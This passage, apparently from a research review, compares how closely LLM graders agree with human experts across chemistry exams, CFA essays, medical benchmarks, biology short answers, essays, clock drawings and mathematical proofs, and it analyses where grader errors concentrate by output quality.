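This figure is probably higher than a new set of guides would give, because the team adjusted the prompt on the same 30 guides it used for the test. It also changed three of the maintainer's scores after the comparison showed they were inconsistent. The fourth version of the prompt had already reached 128, and later edits mostly replaced old errors with new ones. For example, agreement on the section that describes the solution fell from 26 guides to 21 between the sixth version and the last.

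For the section that describes the problem a practice addresses, the intraclass correlation between Gemini's scores and the maintainer's was 0.10. Gemini was within one point of the maintainer on 28 of 30 guides, but the maintainer never scored this section below 3, so giving every guide a 4 would have been within one point on all 30.

### Output by models

The Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) programme qualifies investment professionals through three exams, the last of which, Level III, includes essay questions. In *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale*, Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues (2025) had 23 language models each answer 43 essay questions from mock exams, producing 989 answers. GPT-4.1 graded each answer, with the question, a reference answer and the marking details in its prompt. A certified CFA Level III grader also scored all the answers.

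In July 2025, GPT-4.1 matched the human grader's score on 70.4% of the answers. The rate was lowest for answers by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model (63%), and highest for those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet (81%). On a scale of 0 to 100, the human's average was 68.4 and GPT-4.1's was 62.8. Spread over the exam, that 5.6-point difference is only about 0.2 points per question. But when the two graders disagreed, the variance that Shetty and colleagues report implies a typical gap of about two points, on questions worth three and a half points on average.

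A difference of that size matters near a pass mark. Shetty and colleagues use a pass mark of 65% for the whole exam, half of which is multiple choice. If the same mark applied to the essays alone, the human would have passed five of the 23 models that the LLM grader failed, and the LLM grader would have passed none that the human failed.

Shetty and colleagues suggest two reasons for the strictness but could not test either. They had instructed the grader to be strict and follow the marking details exactly, and the reference answers were generally shorter than the models' answers. However, the grader gave higher marks than the human did to answers from o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. It was harshest on answers from GPT-4.1, marking them 14.1 points lower than the human did. GPT-4.1 was also the grader, so this is the opposite of what one would expect if models favoured their own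 writing.

The most recent measurements come from medicine. HealthBench, a widely used test of medical advice, consists of conversations between a user and an AI system. For each conversation, physicians wrote criteria that earn or lose points, and an LLM grader decides whether an answer meets each one. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 of these conversations to Japanese medical practice and tested nine grader set-ups from late 2026 on 997 criteria, applied to 77 answers by commercial models. Two physicians judged each answer, and a group that included physicians settled disagreements.

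Their main statistic is *balanced F1*, also called macro-F1. For the verdict "met", F1 is

2 × criteria that both sides call met / (criteria the grader calls met + criteria the physicians call met).

The same calculation for "not met" gives a second F1, and balanced F1 is the average of the two. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark that follows the same procedure, prefers balanced F1 to raw agreement, which can be high just because one outcome is more common. A grader that answered "not met" every time would agree with the physicians on 52% of the Japanese criteria but have a balanced F1 of only 0.34.

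Hisada and colleagues measured nine graders against the settled verdict, and the scores ranged from 0.795 (GPT-6.1-Sol) to 0.851 (Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model with its reasoning switched off). The two physicians scored higher against the same verdict, at 0.858 and 0.898, but this comparison favours them because their own judgments went into the verdict. Measured against each other, the physicians reached only 0.756, which is below every grader's score. That comparison favours the graders, since they were measured against the settled verdict rather than against an individual physician.

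Hisada and colleagues also did a smaller check that avoids both problems. They ran graders in English on 52 of the conversations, for which the public HealthBench data include 852 judgments by individual physicians. The graders agreed with the physicians somewhat less (balanced F1 of 0.667 to 0.674) than the physicians agreed with one another (0.728).

Other medical benchmarks are designed to make the comparison fair. *PanCanBench* (2026), on pancreatic cancer, measures its GPT-5 grader's agreement with each of two oncology fellows, averages the results, and compares that average with the fellows' agreement with each other. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compares each of three chief physicians with a reference derived from the other two. However, its standard for an acceptable grader is loose. The grader qualifies if its macro-F1 reaches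 the lower quartile of the physicians' values, or if its 95% confidence interval includes their mean. A small sample makes the second condition easier to meet because it widens the interval.

All nine graders in the Japanese study gave lower scores on average than the physicians. On a scale with a maximum of 1, their mean signed errors ranged from −0.05 for Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning to −0.22 for GPT-6.1-Sol. Under the HealthBench prompt, a criterion counts as met only if every part of it is met. This makes positive points harder to earn and may contribute to the lower scores.

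*PaperBench* (2025) tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of machine-learning papers. It breaks each paper down into small requirements that a replication passes or fails. Grading one replication by hand took experts tens of hours. To test the automated judge, the PaperBench team graded five partial replications by hand. OpenAI's o3-mini matched the team's grades on 83% of the requirements, averaged across papers, at $66 per paper. The larger o1 matched 84% at $830 per paper. GPT-4o matched 74%, and random verdicts matched 48%.

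Five replications are a small sample, however many requirements each contains, because a judge that misinterprets how one replication's code is organised will probably misgrade many of its requirements. The published averages also don't show whether the judge's mistakes were mostly false passes or false failures.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI benchmark that covers professional work from 44 occupations, such as spreadsheets, presentations and legal documents. Professionals compared a model's work with a human professional's and chose the better one, taking over an hour per comparison. A grader based on GPT-5 made the same comparisons and agreed with the professionals 65.7% of the time, while the professionals agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

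These percentages come from pairwise comparisons, not scores on a scale, and they are less impressive than they look. Patwardhan and colleagues count a tie against a win as half an agreement, so a grader that always declared a tie would get at least 50%. The grader agreed less with the professionals on work by capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models favour their own responses, which makes the harsh treatment of GPT-4.1's finance essays more puzzling. They left out 12 of the 220 tasks, on which the grader often failed or was likely to be unreliable, for instance because it could not use the internet or run programming languages other than Python.

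### Experts and other raters

Many published agreement rates come from comparisons with students or paid online workers, who are cheaper than experts. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason not to apply such rates to expert work. Its collection, JUDGE-BENCH, contains 20 data sets with human judgments of more than 70,000 items. Most of the tasks concern language, such as rating translations, summaries and dialogue, but some involve mathematical reasoning or medical safety. The team tested 11 models from 2024 on all 20 data sets.

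For ratings on a scale, Bavaresco and colleagues used Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of the two sets of scores. GPT-4o had the highest average correlation, 0.50, with results ranging from 0.82 for the reasoning in solutions to school mathematics problems to 0.17 for one set of Chinese–English translations. On these scales, all 11 models correlated better with non-experts' ratings than with experts'. The researchers suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features that language models also pick up, while experts apply stricter criteria from their field.

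The comparison between experts and non-experts relies mostly on different data sets, so the experts may have rated harder material. A better test would have both groups score the same items. Until someone runs that test on technical work, good agreement with students, like that found by Li and colleagues in their study of grading scales, is weak evidence that a model would agree with specialists.

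JUDGE-BENCH also found that every model agreed more closely with people on human-written text than on machine-written text, again across different data sets. If that carries over to technical fields, a grader tested on student exams will match experts less closely on the output of other models, which is what developers most often want to grade.

### The rates side by side

In the table, a negative bias means that the grader was stricter than the experts.

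| Work graded | Outputs and scale | Grader | Experts | Exact agreement | Within one, or nearest statistic | Bias | Expert–expert agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *By people* | | | | | | | |
| Chemistry exam (Cvengros and Kortemeyer) | 13,616 problem parts; mostly quarter-point steps | o4-mini, 2025 | Teaching assistants, one per part | 64% | 73–85% within a quarter point | −0.08 points per part | – |
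| Engineering ethics papers (Gray and Fragoso-Diaz) | 69 papers; 0–4 | ChatGPT 5.2, 2026 | Two instructors, agreed score | 42% | 78% | −0.71 | – |
| Teaching guides (Menon and colleagues) | 150 sections; 0–5 in half points | Gemini, 2026 | One maintainer | – | 85% | +0.37 | – |
| *By models* | | | | | | | |
| CFA essays (Shetty and colleagues) | 989 answers; points vary by question | GPT-4.1, July 2025 | One certified grader | 70% | – | −5.6 out of 100 | – |
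| Health answers (Hisada and colleagues) | 997 criteria in 77 answers; met or not met | Nine set-ups, late 2026 | Two physicians, disagreements settled | – | Balanced F1 0.80–0.85 | −0.05 to −0.22 out of 1 | 76%; balanced F1 0.76 |
| Replications of papers (*PaperBench*) | Five replications; pass or fail per requirement | o3-mini, April 2025 | The benchmark's team | 83% | F1 0.83 | – | – |
| Professional work (Patwardhan and colleagues) | 208 tasks; better, worse or tie | GPT-5, October 2025 | Professionals in the same occupation | 66%, ties count half | – | – | 71% |
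| *Mixed* | | | | | | | |
| Language tasks (Bavaresco and colleagues) | Over 70,000 items; various scales | GPT-4o, 2024 | Experts and non-experts | – | Average rank correlation 0.50 | – | Varies by data set |

The exact-agreement column is not a ranking of fields, because the graders had different numbers of scores to choose from. PaperBench's judge chooses between two verdicts, so random guessing would be right about half the time. The chemistry grader had many possible scores, with 27 different ones across the exam, so its 64% may be the stronger result. The distribution of scores matters as much as the number of possible scores, as the ethics papers show.

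The experts also differ between studies. They include a certified CFA grader, a teaching assistant who had practised on twenty answers with the instructor, and the maintainer of a set of guides. All are qualified for their task, but their scores are unlikely to be equally consistent. Only the health study and GDPval report how often experts agreed with each other.

The effect of a grading bias also depends on how the pass mark is set. At ETH Zurich, as at many German-speaking universities, examiners often set the pass mark after looking at the distribution of scores. If a grader takes 3.7 points off everyone, the pass mark can move down with the scores, and few results change. The CFA pass mark does not adjust to a strict grader, so some candidates who would otherwise narrowly pass would fail.

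### What holds across the fields

Five of the studies measured whether the LLM grader was too strict or too lenient, and in four of them it was too strict. This goes against the common view that LLMs grade leniently. However, all five studies gave the grader a rubric, a marking scheme or written criteria, so they cannot show how strict it would have been using its own standard.

Much of the strictness seems to come from reading the rules literally. The ETH assistants rewarded serious attempts and correct work based on wrong numbers from an earlier step, the finance prompt ruled out partial credit based on the grader's own judgment, and the HealthBench prompt required every part of a criterion to be met. Whether the grader is wrong depends on whether the standard is the written rules or the expert's habits. If it is the habits, an examiner can write some of them down. The rule about carried-over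 numbers is easy to state, but "a serious attempt" is much harder to define.

The chemistry grader was strict on average but too generous on one part in seven. For example, it gave full points for an equation that formed sodium hydride from charged particles, although the charges did not balance. As Cvengros and Kortemeyer point out, students rarely complain about points they did not earn, so an appeals process will find the harsh errors but not the generous ones.

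In studies that compared LLM graders and experts on roughly equal terms, graders agreed with experts slightly less than experts agreed with each other. The figures were 66% against 71% for professional work, and 0.67 against 0.73 for the English health answers. This is close enough for a grader to be useful, but the experts often disagreed with each other in both cases, so coming close to their level of agreement is a modest standard.

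Newer or larger models did not reliably do better. On the Japanese health answers, GPT-6.1-Sol agreed with the physicians less than any other model did, including an open model that runs on a single graphics processor. Letting that open model reason before grading lowered its balanced F1 from 0.85 to about 0.82. ChatGPT 5.2 had the lowest exact agreement in the table, though its task sounds easier than chemistry. A grader's record in one field, or a model's general reputation, is therefore a poor substitute for expert scores on the work it will grade.

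## How the grader's error changes with the quality of the output

In the invented example of 100 outputs, the LLM grader scored 0.35 points too high on average, but its error was quite different for weak, middling and strong outputs.

| Expert's score | Outputs | Mean signed error | Error predicted by a straight line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | +0.40 | +0.79 | −0.39 |
| 2 | 20 | +0.65 | +0.59 | +0.06 |
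| 3 | 30 | +0.60 | +0.38 | +0.22 |
| 4 | 25 | +0.12 | +0.18 | −0.06 |
| 5 | 15 | −0.20 | −0.03 | −0.17 |

On average, the grader's scores are over half a point too high for outputs that the expert scored 2 or 3, nearly right for 4s, and slightly too low for 5s. If a developer tested it on equal numbers of 4s and 5s, its mean signed error would be −0.04 and it would look unbiased. On equal numbers of 2s and 3s, its mean signed error would be about +0.6.

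Averages from real studies can hide differences in the same way. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, 2026) compared three LLM graders with instructors on 3,041 computer-science answers, scored from 0 to 10. DeepSeek-V3.2 was 0.55 points too strict on average, but 1.16 points too strict on questions about software architecture and 0.32 points too generous on questions about a web framework. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had an average error of only +0.06 points but was typically off by 1.22. The study doesn't break down errors by score, so it's unclear whether Gemini's generous errors fell on the weak answers.

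### Why the error varies

Part of the pattern comes from the limits of the scale. Scores run from 1 to 5, so a grader's mistakes can only be too generous on an output that deserves a 1 and too harsh on one that deserves a 5. Consider a grader that gives the expert's score 60% of the time and otherwise goes one point higher or lower with equal probability, keeping the expert's score if the change would fall outside the scale. This grader is not biased toward high or low scores, but its mean signed error is +0.20 at 1 and −0.20 at 5. The −0.20 at 5 in the table could have arisen this way.

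Uncertainty can also pull scores toward the middle. Suppose a grader matches the expert on four outputs in five and picks at random on the fifth, from a mix of scores that averages 3.15. Outputs that deserve a 1 then gain 0.43 points on average, and those that deserve a 5 lose 0.37. A grader that avoids extreme scores has much the same effect. Both graders overrate weak work and underrate strong work, even if their average score is no higher than the expert's.

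The third possibility is that the grader really does give too much credit to partly right work. A straight line fitted to the errors gives a rough way to look for this:

expected error = 0.35 − 0.205 × (*e* − 3.15)

Here *e* is the expert's score for an output and 3.15 is the expert's average score. The grader's average generosity is 0.35, and −0.205 measures how strongly its scores are pulled toward the middle. The line predicts an error of +0.38 at a score of 3, but the actual error is +0.60. It predicts +0.79 at a score of 1, but the actual error is +0.40 because the grader recognises most of the hopeless outputs. The extra generosity is therefore concentrated on work that is partly right.

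The extra 0.22 at a score of 3 is based on 30 outputs and has a margin of error of about ±0.27, so it could be due to chance. A real study would need a good number of outputs at each score to show that the grader's error is larger at one of them.

The expert's own mistakes can also make an accurate grader seem biased toward the middle of the scale. Some outputs that the expert scores 1 deserve a 2, and some of the 5s deserve a 4, so anyone who scored them correctly would seem generous to weak work and harsh to strong work. To distinguish this effect from a real bias, researchers can have a second expert score the same outputs and compare that expert's error at each level with the grader's.

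### Two biology questions, level by level

*Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues, May 2026), a study from the Weizmann Institute in Israel and the testing organisation ETS, included a second expert. It used two questions in Hebrew for high-school students, one on how carbon monoxide from cigarette smoke makes exercise harder and the other on how a lack of red blood cells does. 152 students answered both, giving 304 test answers.

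Both questions had the same ten yes-or-no criteria, each for something a full explanation should contain. The biology education expert who developed the criteria scored every answer, and her scores were the reference. A second biology education expert scored the same answers after a short refresher on the rubric.

The LLM graders were GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5. Each judged one criterion at a time, using five example answers that met the criterion and five that did not. Each model made every judgment three times, and the majority verdict counted. The team also trained a much smaller Hebrew language model (an encoder) on answers from 669 earlier students.

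The table shows the average number of criteria, out of ten, on which each scorer differed from the first expert. Each cell gives the figure for the smoking question, then the figure for the blood-cell question.

| Criteria met | Second expert | Trained encoder | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.09 / 0.17 | 1.10 / 0.71 | 0.60 / 0.29 | 0.80 / 5.57 |
| 1 | 0.12 / 0.38 | 0.25 / 0.50 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.40 / 0.70 | 0.40 / 4.90 |
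| 2 | 0.08 / 0.50 | 0.23 / 0.75 | 1.32 / 0.57 | 0.64 / 0.57 | 0.64 / 5.14 |
| 3 | 0.67 / 0.45 | 1.33 / 0.64 | 2.45 / 1.43 | 2.09 / 0.71 | 1.27 / 4.38 |
| 4 | 0.45 / 0.14 | 1.27 / 0.86 | 2.25 / 2.50 | 2.17 / 2.62 | 1.33 / 4.25 |
| 5 | 0.12 / 0.33 | 1.12 / 1.50 | 2.70 / 2.33 | 2.40 / 2.22 | 1.30 / 4.00 |
| 6 | 0.43 / 0.50 | 0.91 / 1.29 | 2.96 / 2.61 | 2.43 / 2.78 | 1.61 / 4.06 |
| 7 | 0.12 / 0.11 | 1.44 / 1.39 | 2.44 / 2.59 | 2.33 / 2.55 | 1.22 / 3.50 |
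| 8 | 0.12 / 0.42 | 0.56 / 1.23 | 1.38 / 1.32 | 1.38 / 1.82 | 0.88 / 2.70 |
| 9 | 0 / 0.25 | 1.17 / 1.12 | 0.67 / 0.71 | 0.83 / 0.88 | 0.50 / 1.76 |
| 10 | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0.27 / 1.18 | 0.09 / 0 | 0.18 / 0 | 0.09 / 2.18 |

GPT-5.2 judged complete answers almost perfectly and did fairly well on answers that met none of the criteria, but it did much worse on answers that met only some. On answers to the smoking question that met five of the ten criteria, it differed from the first expert on an average of 2.70 criteria, while the second expert differed from the first on 0.12. GPT-4o, an older model, had the same pattern and was slightly closer to the first expert overall. Each question has only about 14 answers per level, so the results for any one level are noisy, but errors were larger on partly correct answers for both questions.

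More data on the task reduced the graders' error on half-right answers. GPT-4o's disagreement on half-right answers about smoking rose from 2.40 to 3.50 when it had two examples per criterion instead of ten. The encoder, which was trained on hundreds of scored answers, had a disagreement of 1.12.

GPT-5.2 differed from the expert more than twice as much on half-right answers as at scores of 0 and 10. The limits of the scale don't explain this, because the grader makes ten separate decisions about every answer and so has as many chances to go wrong on an empty answer as on a half-right one. A tendency to give middling scores doesn't explain it either, because that would make the disagreement largest at 0 and 10.

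Simple leniency, where GPT-5.2 credits every missing criterion at the same rate, doesn't explain the pattern either, because its average error on smoking answers that met five of the ten criteria was 2.70, more than four times what that rate would predict. On answers that met none, it wrongly credited an average of 1.10 criteria, or 11%. At that rate, it would wrongly credit 0.55 of the five criteria missing from a half-complete answer. It also wrongly refused 1% of the criteria on complete answers, which would add 0.05 and bring the expected error to 0.60.

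So the grader must be less accurate on each criterion when an answer is half right, probably because such answers contain more near misses. One criterion requires the answer to mention a change in the rate or amount of energy production. If a student wrote that a smoker "has no energy left to run", the grader would have to decide whether that was close enough. The grader faces fewer such decisions with empty or complete answers.

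The second expert had no such trouble, but that may not be typical of experts. The two experts had scored some of the earlier answers together and had agreed very closely on others (kappas of 0.89 to 0.98 on individual criteria). They had probably settled many borderline cases between them.

Claude Opus 4.5 was the best of the LLM graders on the smoking question but by far the worst on the red blood cell question, where its errors do fit simple leniency. On average, it credited 5.57 of the ten criteria to answers that met none of them and refused 2.18 to answers that met all ten. At those rates, it would differ from the expert on about 3.9 criteria for half-right answers, and it actually differed on 4.00. It is unclear why this happened on only one question. The prompts came from earlier work with GPT-4o, and Gurin Schleifer and colleagues note that prompts written for each model might have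 given different patterns.

The study measures the size of the disagreement but not its direction. Every error must be too generous on an answer that meets none of the criteria and too harsh on one that meets all ten. For answers in between, GPT-5.2's 2.70 errors could all be in the same direction, or they could partly cancel out and leave the total score nearly right. The results therefore show that LLM graders are least reliable on partly right answers, but can't show whether the graders are too generous to those answers.

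### Essays and clock drawings

Holistic marks, where the grader gives one number for the whole piece, show a different pattern. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a 2026 report from a project led at the University of Cambridge, covers 761 psychology essays by 125 undergraduates at Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan. Examiners had marked the essays out of 100 for real assessments between 2022 and 2025. The team had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash mark them again and compared the models' marks with the examiners'.

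All three models marked weak essays higher than examiners did and strong essays lower. On average, every model added several points to an essay that examiners gave 50 and took several points off one that they gave 75. Model and examiner marks agreed on average somewhere between the upper 50s and the low 60s. Deborah Talmi, the project's leader, warned in a University of Cambridge (2026) announcement that relying on such models would give marking that "underestimates brilliance".

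The team had tried to prevent this by testing 27 prompts per model, some of which described the usual spread of marks and told the model to avoid bunching them. The effect remained even with the best prompts. Combining the three models' marks didn't remove it either, since all three erred in the same direction.

An examiner's mark of 50 or 75 is far from either end of the scale, so the scale's limits explain little here. Errors in the examiners' own marks could explain more. Suppose two examiners' marks correlate at 0.6 and have the same spread and the same average of 62. Essays that the first examiner gives 75 would then get about 70 from the second on average, and essays that the first gives 50 would get about 55. A second human marker would thus also differ from the first by several points, in the same directions as the LLM grader. The 0.6 is an assumption, and the real marks had been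 moderated, which should make them more consistent. But OpRaise describes agreement between essay markers as often only moderate, and it does not report how a second marker's marks differed from the first's at each level.

The spread of the marks is better evidence of caution. A second examiner's marks should be about as spread out as the first's, but the models' marks were bunched more closely in every case. OpRaise measures this with a compression score, where 1 means that the model's marks are as spread out as the human marks. The scores ran from 0.47, for Gemini on the Cambridge essays, to 0.82, for Claude on the Nottingham ones. Some bunching is harmless. Under the same assumption of a 0.6 correlation, a perfect marker's marks would be about 0.77 times as spread out as an examiner's, because they would contain no random error. Claude's 0.82 could therefore reflect lower random error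 rather than caution, but Gemini's 0.47 is much too low for that.

*MAGIC* (Jordan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested small open models on 48 practice essays for a graduate admissions exam and found that the models' scores also clustered near the middle of the 0–6 scale, while human scores covered the whole range.

*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner check, because the researchers chose how many items to include at each score. They tested GPT-5 on the Clock Drawing Test, a dementia test in which a patient draws a clock face set to ten past eleven and a clinician scores it from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The sample had 100 drawings at each score except 0, which had 97. GPT-5 was within a point of the reference score on 92% of the drawings, but it gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings with a reference score of 0, and a 4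 to 60 of the 100 with a reference score of 5. The published counts imply a mean signed error of at least +0.7 at a reference score of 0 and about −1 or lower at 5. At 2 and 3, the errors were smaller and more balanced.

Some of this shift toward the middle is unavoidable, because a grader can't score below the bottom of the scale or above the top. But a comparison in the same study suggests that these limits don't explain all of it. Zhang and colleagues also trained an image model on scored clock drawings, using the same scale. It was within a point 91% of the time, about as often as GPT-5, but it moved drawings toward the middle in 26% of cases, compared with 34% for GPT-5.

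Zhang and colleagues argue that GPT-5 could recognise a perfect clock but was reluctant to give it a 5. Their evidence is that it gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings that deserved a 4, but to only 22 of those that deserved a 5. A grader that can't distinguish a 4 from a 5 could produce the same figures. Adding thirty scored example drawings to the prompt raised accuracy on perfect clocks from 22% to 52%, so the errors on those clocks came partly from failing to recognise a 5. Accuracy on the worst drawings, which matter most in screening, rose only from 35% to 41%.

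### Proofs, physics and code

Few studies of technical work report whether the grader scores too high or too low at each level of quality. *RefGrader* (October 2025) reports this for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which graded model-written olympiad proofs from 0 to 7 without a reference solution. The model tended to score proofs too high when people had given them 0 to 4. Its most common errors on proofs worth 0 to 3 were a few points too high. There was little over-scoring of proofs worth 5 or more, and the model's scores for them were much closer to the human ones.

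The grader seems more likely to be giving incomplete arguments too much credit than pulling all scores toward the middle, because there is little sign that the best proofs lost points. Ma and colleagues also found that a grader without reference material scored weak proofs 1.7 points too high.

The over-scoring was a serious problem for anyone who needs exact scores. On the 2025 olympiad problems, Gemini's score was within one point of the human score on only 32% of the proofs. Giving every proof the most common human score would have come that close on 56%. *RefGrader* still concludes that Gemini would have separated correct proofs from incorrect ones well, because so many of its errors were on proofs that would fail anyway.

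Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, had several models use a mark scheme to grade three GPT-4o solutions to each of 18 university physics problems. They fitted a straight line to each model's marks against the human marks, both as percentages. The *slope* is how much the model's mark rises when the human mark rises by one point, and the *intercept* is the mark the line predicts for a solution that humans marked at zero. The last three columns are calculated from the slope and intercept.

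| Grader | When it graded | Slope | Intercept | Error at a human mark of 25% | Error at 50% | Error at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | March 2025 | 0.23 | 78.8 | +59 | +40 | +2 |
| o3-mini-high | March 2025 | 0.69 | 31.4 | +24 | +16 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2026 | 0.76 | 16.9 | +11 | +5 | −7 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | January 2026 | 0.69 | 30.7 | +23 | +15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | January 2026 | 0.90 | 9.6 | +7 | +5 | 0 |
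| DeepSeek-V3.2 | January 2026 | 0.96 | 2.1 | +1 | 0 | −2 |

ChatGPT-5.1 graded correct solutions accurately but was more generous the worse a solution was. On average, it gave back about 31% of the marks the human deducted. Gemini 2.5 Flash was too generous to weak solutions and slightly harsh on correct ones, consistent with marks pulled toward the middle of the scale. DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed close to the human marks at all levels of quality, but it was far too strict on some questions. On two of them, it averaged about 31 percentage points below the human mark.

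The January 2026 graders were mostly much better than the March 2025 ones, but the method had also changed. In March 2025 each model graded three solutions in one prompt, and its grade for the first may have influenced its grades for the others. A straight line also can't show a bulge in the middle like the one in the biology study. With only 54 solutions, the figures at 25% are uncertain.

On handwritten solutions in the same study, the models graded flawless scripts almost without error but were slightly too generous to flawed ones, mainly those with low human marks. Two examples suggest where the extra marks come from. In one, the student used 0.16 m for a distance that the question gave as 0.15 m. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated this as a slip and gave 4 out of 5, while the human marker gave 1 because the mistake carried into everything that followed. In the other, the student left out a whole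 step of a relativity problem, and every model gave the same 7 out of 13. A missing step loses a fixed number of marks, whereas a wrong step requires the marker to decide how much of the later work still counts. Donaldson and colleagues note that another human might have marked the first script differently.

LLM graders mostly gave full marks to correct proofs, physics solutions and biology answers, but marked down excellent essays and accurate clocks. This is probably because the top mark means different things. For a proof, it means that nothing is missing or wrong, which a grader can check, while an essay mark of 75 means that an examiner found the work outstanding, which a grader can't establish by going through a list of steps.

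LLM graders sometimes give partly right technical work too little credit. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026), six graders, including ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, marked about 28 discrete mathematics exams. The first prompt asked for explicit evidence and complete justification, and the graders sometimes refused credit for valid but incomplete reasoning. A second prompt, which told them to reward valid ideas even when the presentation was poor, brought all six closer to the human marks. With Claude Opus 4.7, the average gap in the exam total fell from 16.3 points to 11.1. The sample is small and the study has no breakdown by score, but it shows that a strict prompt can make graders give too little credit instead of too much.

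Weak work can also be hard for people to mark. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) examined a computer vision exam that 570 students took at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia. Two people graded each student. Gemini 3 Flash was nearly unbiased overall and differed from the average of the two human marks by 1.64 points out of 35. Most of its remaining error was on low-scoring exams, where the human graders also disagreed more with each other. Unlike in the biology study, some of the model's apparent error on those exams may come from uncertainty in the human marks.

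### What this does to comparisons between models

Developers often use a grader to compare two models, and an error that changes with quality does not cancel out of the comparison as a constant error would. Suppose the expert in the 1-to-5 example rates half of an old model's outputs 2 and half 3, and rates half of a new model's outputs 4 and half 5. The expert's averages are 2.5 and 4.5, an improvement of 2 points. With the errors in the first table, the grader's averages are about 3.1 and 4.5, an improvement of about 1.3 points.

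The grader still ranks the models correctly, but it understates the improvement by a third because the same grader's mean signed error falls from about +0.6 on the old model's outputs to almost zero on the new model's. If a team measured the bias on the old model's outputs and subtracted it from the new model's scores, those scores would be about 0.6 points too low.

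## Errors that experts catch and graders miss

A grader can give a flawed output too many points either because it misses the flaw or because it describes the flaw correctly but takes off too little. The scores look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires reading the grader's comments as well. The remedies differ, since a grader that misses the flaw has to check more, while one that finds it has to deduct more for it.

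### University proofs and seven graders

For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) collected 272 university mathematics problems at upper-undergraduate and early graduate level. The problems came from ten fields, including analysis, algebra, graph theory and algorithms. Five models tried to prove each one, producing more than 1,300 proofs. A team of 48 experts, all with at least doctoral coursework in mathematics or theoretical computer science, spent over 1,000 hours scoring them. Two experts scored each problem independently where possible, and a third settled disagreements.

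The possible scores were 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1. A 0.9 meant one small oversight, such as a forgotten edge case, and a 0.75 meant a genuine but isolated mistake. A proof needed at least 0.9 to pass.

Seven LLM graders then scored the same proofs. Each received an expert-revised rubric for the problem but no reference solution. It returned only a score and was then asked, in a second message, to explain it. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published rates.

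| Scored by | Proofs passed | False-pass rate | Wrong passes per 100 proofs | Wrong fails per 100 proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 67.7% | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 13 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 12 | 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 24 | 2 |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was the closest to the experts', but partly because the proofs it wrongly failed offset those it wrongly passed. GPT-5.2 Pro misgraded fewer proofs, 18 per 100 compared with DeepSeek-V3's 21. Llama 4 Maverick misgraded 26 per 100, which is only a little better than simply passing every proof, which would have misgraded 32.

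These graders were generous even though they had a rubric, whereas most graders with rubrics in chemistry, finance and medicine were not. The kind of rubric may explain the difference. With a medical checklist, the grader checks whether a particular item is there. The QEDBench rubrics describe levels of quality, so the grader has to decide whether a flaw is an oversight (0.9) or a mistake (0.75), which also determines whether the work passes.

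The direction of the error depended on the field. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 too high on average and Qwen 2.5 Max 0.30 too high. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 was 0.14 too low and Grok 4 was 0.15 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues think the strict graders marked proofs down for omitting steps that experts accept as common knowledge. The quality of the proofs probably matters too. The models wrote many bad proofs in combinatorics, where one model's proofs passed only 9% of the time, and mostly good ones in complex analysis. That left more room to overrate proofs in combinatorics and to underrate them in complex analysis.

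### A broken step in a well-formed argument

One analysis problem fixed an exponent p and required a function g for which the integral of |g|^p is finite but the integral of |g|^q is infinite for every other exponent q. One model's function failed because the second integral was also finite for every q smaller than p. GPT-5.2 Pro, as the grader, identified this error and explained why the model's attempted repair could not work for all those exponents at once. It still gave the proof 0.5 for establishing part of the claim. Experts gave 0 and 0.25 to two failed attempts at the same problem.

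The grader here found the error but deducted too few points for it. Gonzalez and colleagues describe such graders as treating a proof as a "bag of valid mathematical statements", in which each correct statement earns some credit. An expert checks how much of the proof still follows without the broken step, which is very little if every later step depends on it.

The graders had written these comments after giving the scores. But Gonzalez and colleagues also looked at runs in which graders could write an analysis before deciding, and those graders often described serious flaws and then passed the proof anyway. So asking for reasons first is not enough to fix this kind of error.

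Some LLM graders probably miss logical errors in well-presented proofs. Ma and colleagues read the 20 olympiad proofs with the largest scoring disagreements, all of at least 4 points out of 7. In 16 of them, polished presentation hid a fundamental logical error. Errors that start small and spread also seem hard for models to identify. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) had two LLM judges label the same 600 outputs by type of failure. The judges agreed on 90% of the outputs without a failure, but never on which ones contained an early error that silently spread. No expert took part, but whenever the judges disagreed, at least one of them must have been wrong.

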